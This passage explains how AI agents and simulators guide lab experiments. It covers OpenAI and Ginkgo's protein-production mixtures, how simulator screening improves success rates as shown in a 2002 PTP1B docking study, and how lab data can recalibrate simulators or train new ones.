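OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds automated laboratories, have shown that an AI agent can improve its designs through real experiments. Scientific American describes an OpenAI agent that designed mixtures for making proteins without living cells. Over several rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, it cut production costs by 40% compared with a published benchmark, according to the companies' own preprint. Like the pretrained robots, the agent started with useful knowledge, which came from the scientific literature. The reactions also suited automation,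 because Ginkgo's robots handle plates that hold 384 liquid samples each. Ceramic powders are harder to test in such numbers because they need crucibles and hours in a furnace.

### Letting simulation choose the experiments

When each experiment is slow, a simulator can be very useful even if its predictions are too inaccurate to trust alone. The formula for false successes also applies when a simulator screens candidates for testing. Suppose 1% of candidates work, and the simulator keeps 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. About 14% of the remaining candidates then work, so a laboratory needs about seven experiments per success instead of 100. However, it never tests the fifth of good candidates that the simulator rejects.

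In 2002 Doman and colleagues measured how much testing a docking program saved in a search for molecules that block PTP1B, an enzyme linked to diabetes. Robots tested about 400,000 molecules from a company's collection and found 85 that worked. The researchers also used the program to score 235,000 commercially available molecules, then tested 365 of the best and found 127 that worked. Finding one active molecule took about three tests with docking and 4,700 without it. The difference is far too large for chance to explain, but the ratio won't hold for every project because the two collections were different and the researchers counted even weak blockers as successes.

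Docking is a poor reward for molecule generators, but it worked here because the program could only choose from a fixed list of commercially available molecules and laboratory tests screened out its mistakes.

The laboratory results can then improve the simulator. Some experiments should test candidates with poor scores, because testing only high-scoring candidates can't reveal good ones that the simulator scored too low. If a laboratory tests 50 rejected candidates and five work, the screening is discarding valuable materials and needs recalibration.

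Experiments can also supply data for building new simulators. According to Scientific American, researchers at the A-Lab currently see only a reaction's ingredients and final product, but the lab is installing furnaces that will record reactions as they happen. Atomic simulations can't reproduce a 12-hour firing, but a network trained on enough of these recordings might predict the effect of changing the temperature halfway through. An agent could then practise running the furnace in that learned simulator and test its best recipes in the real one.
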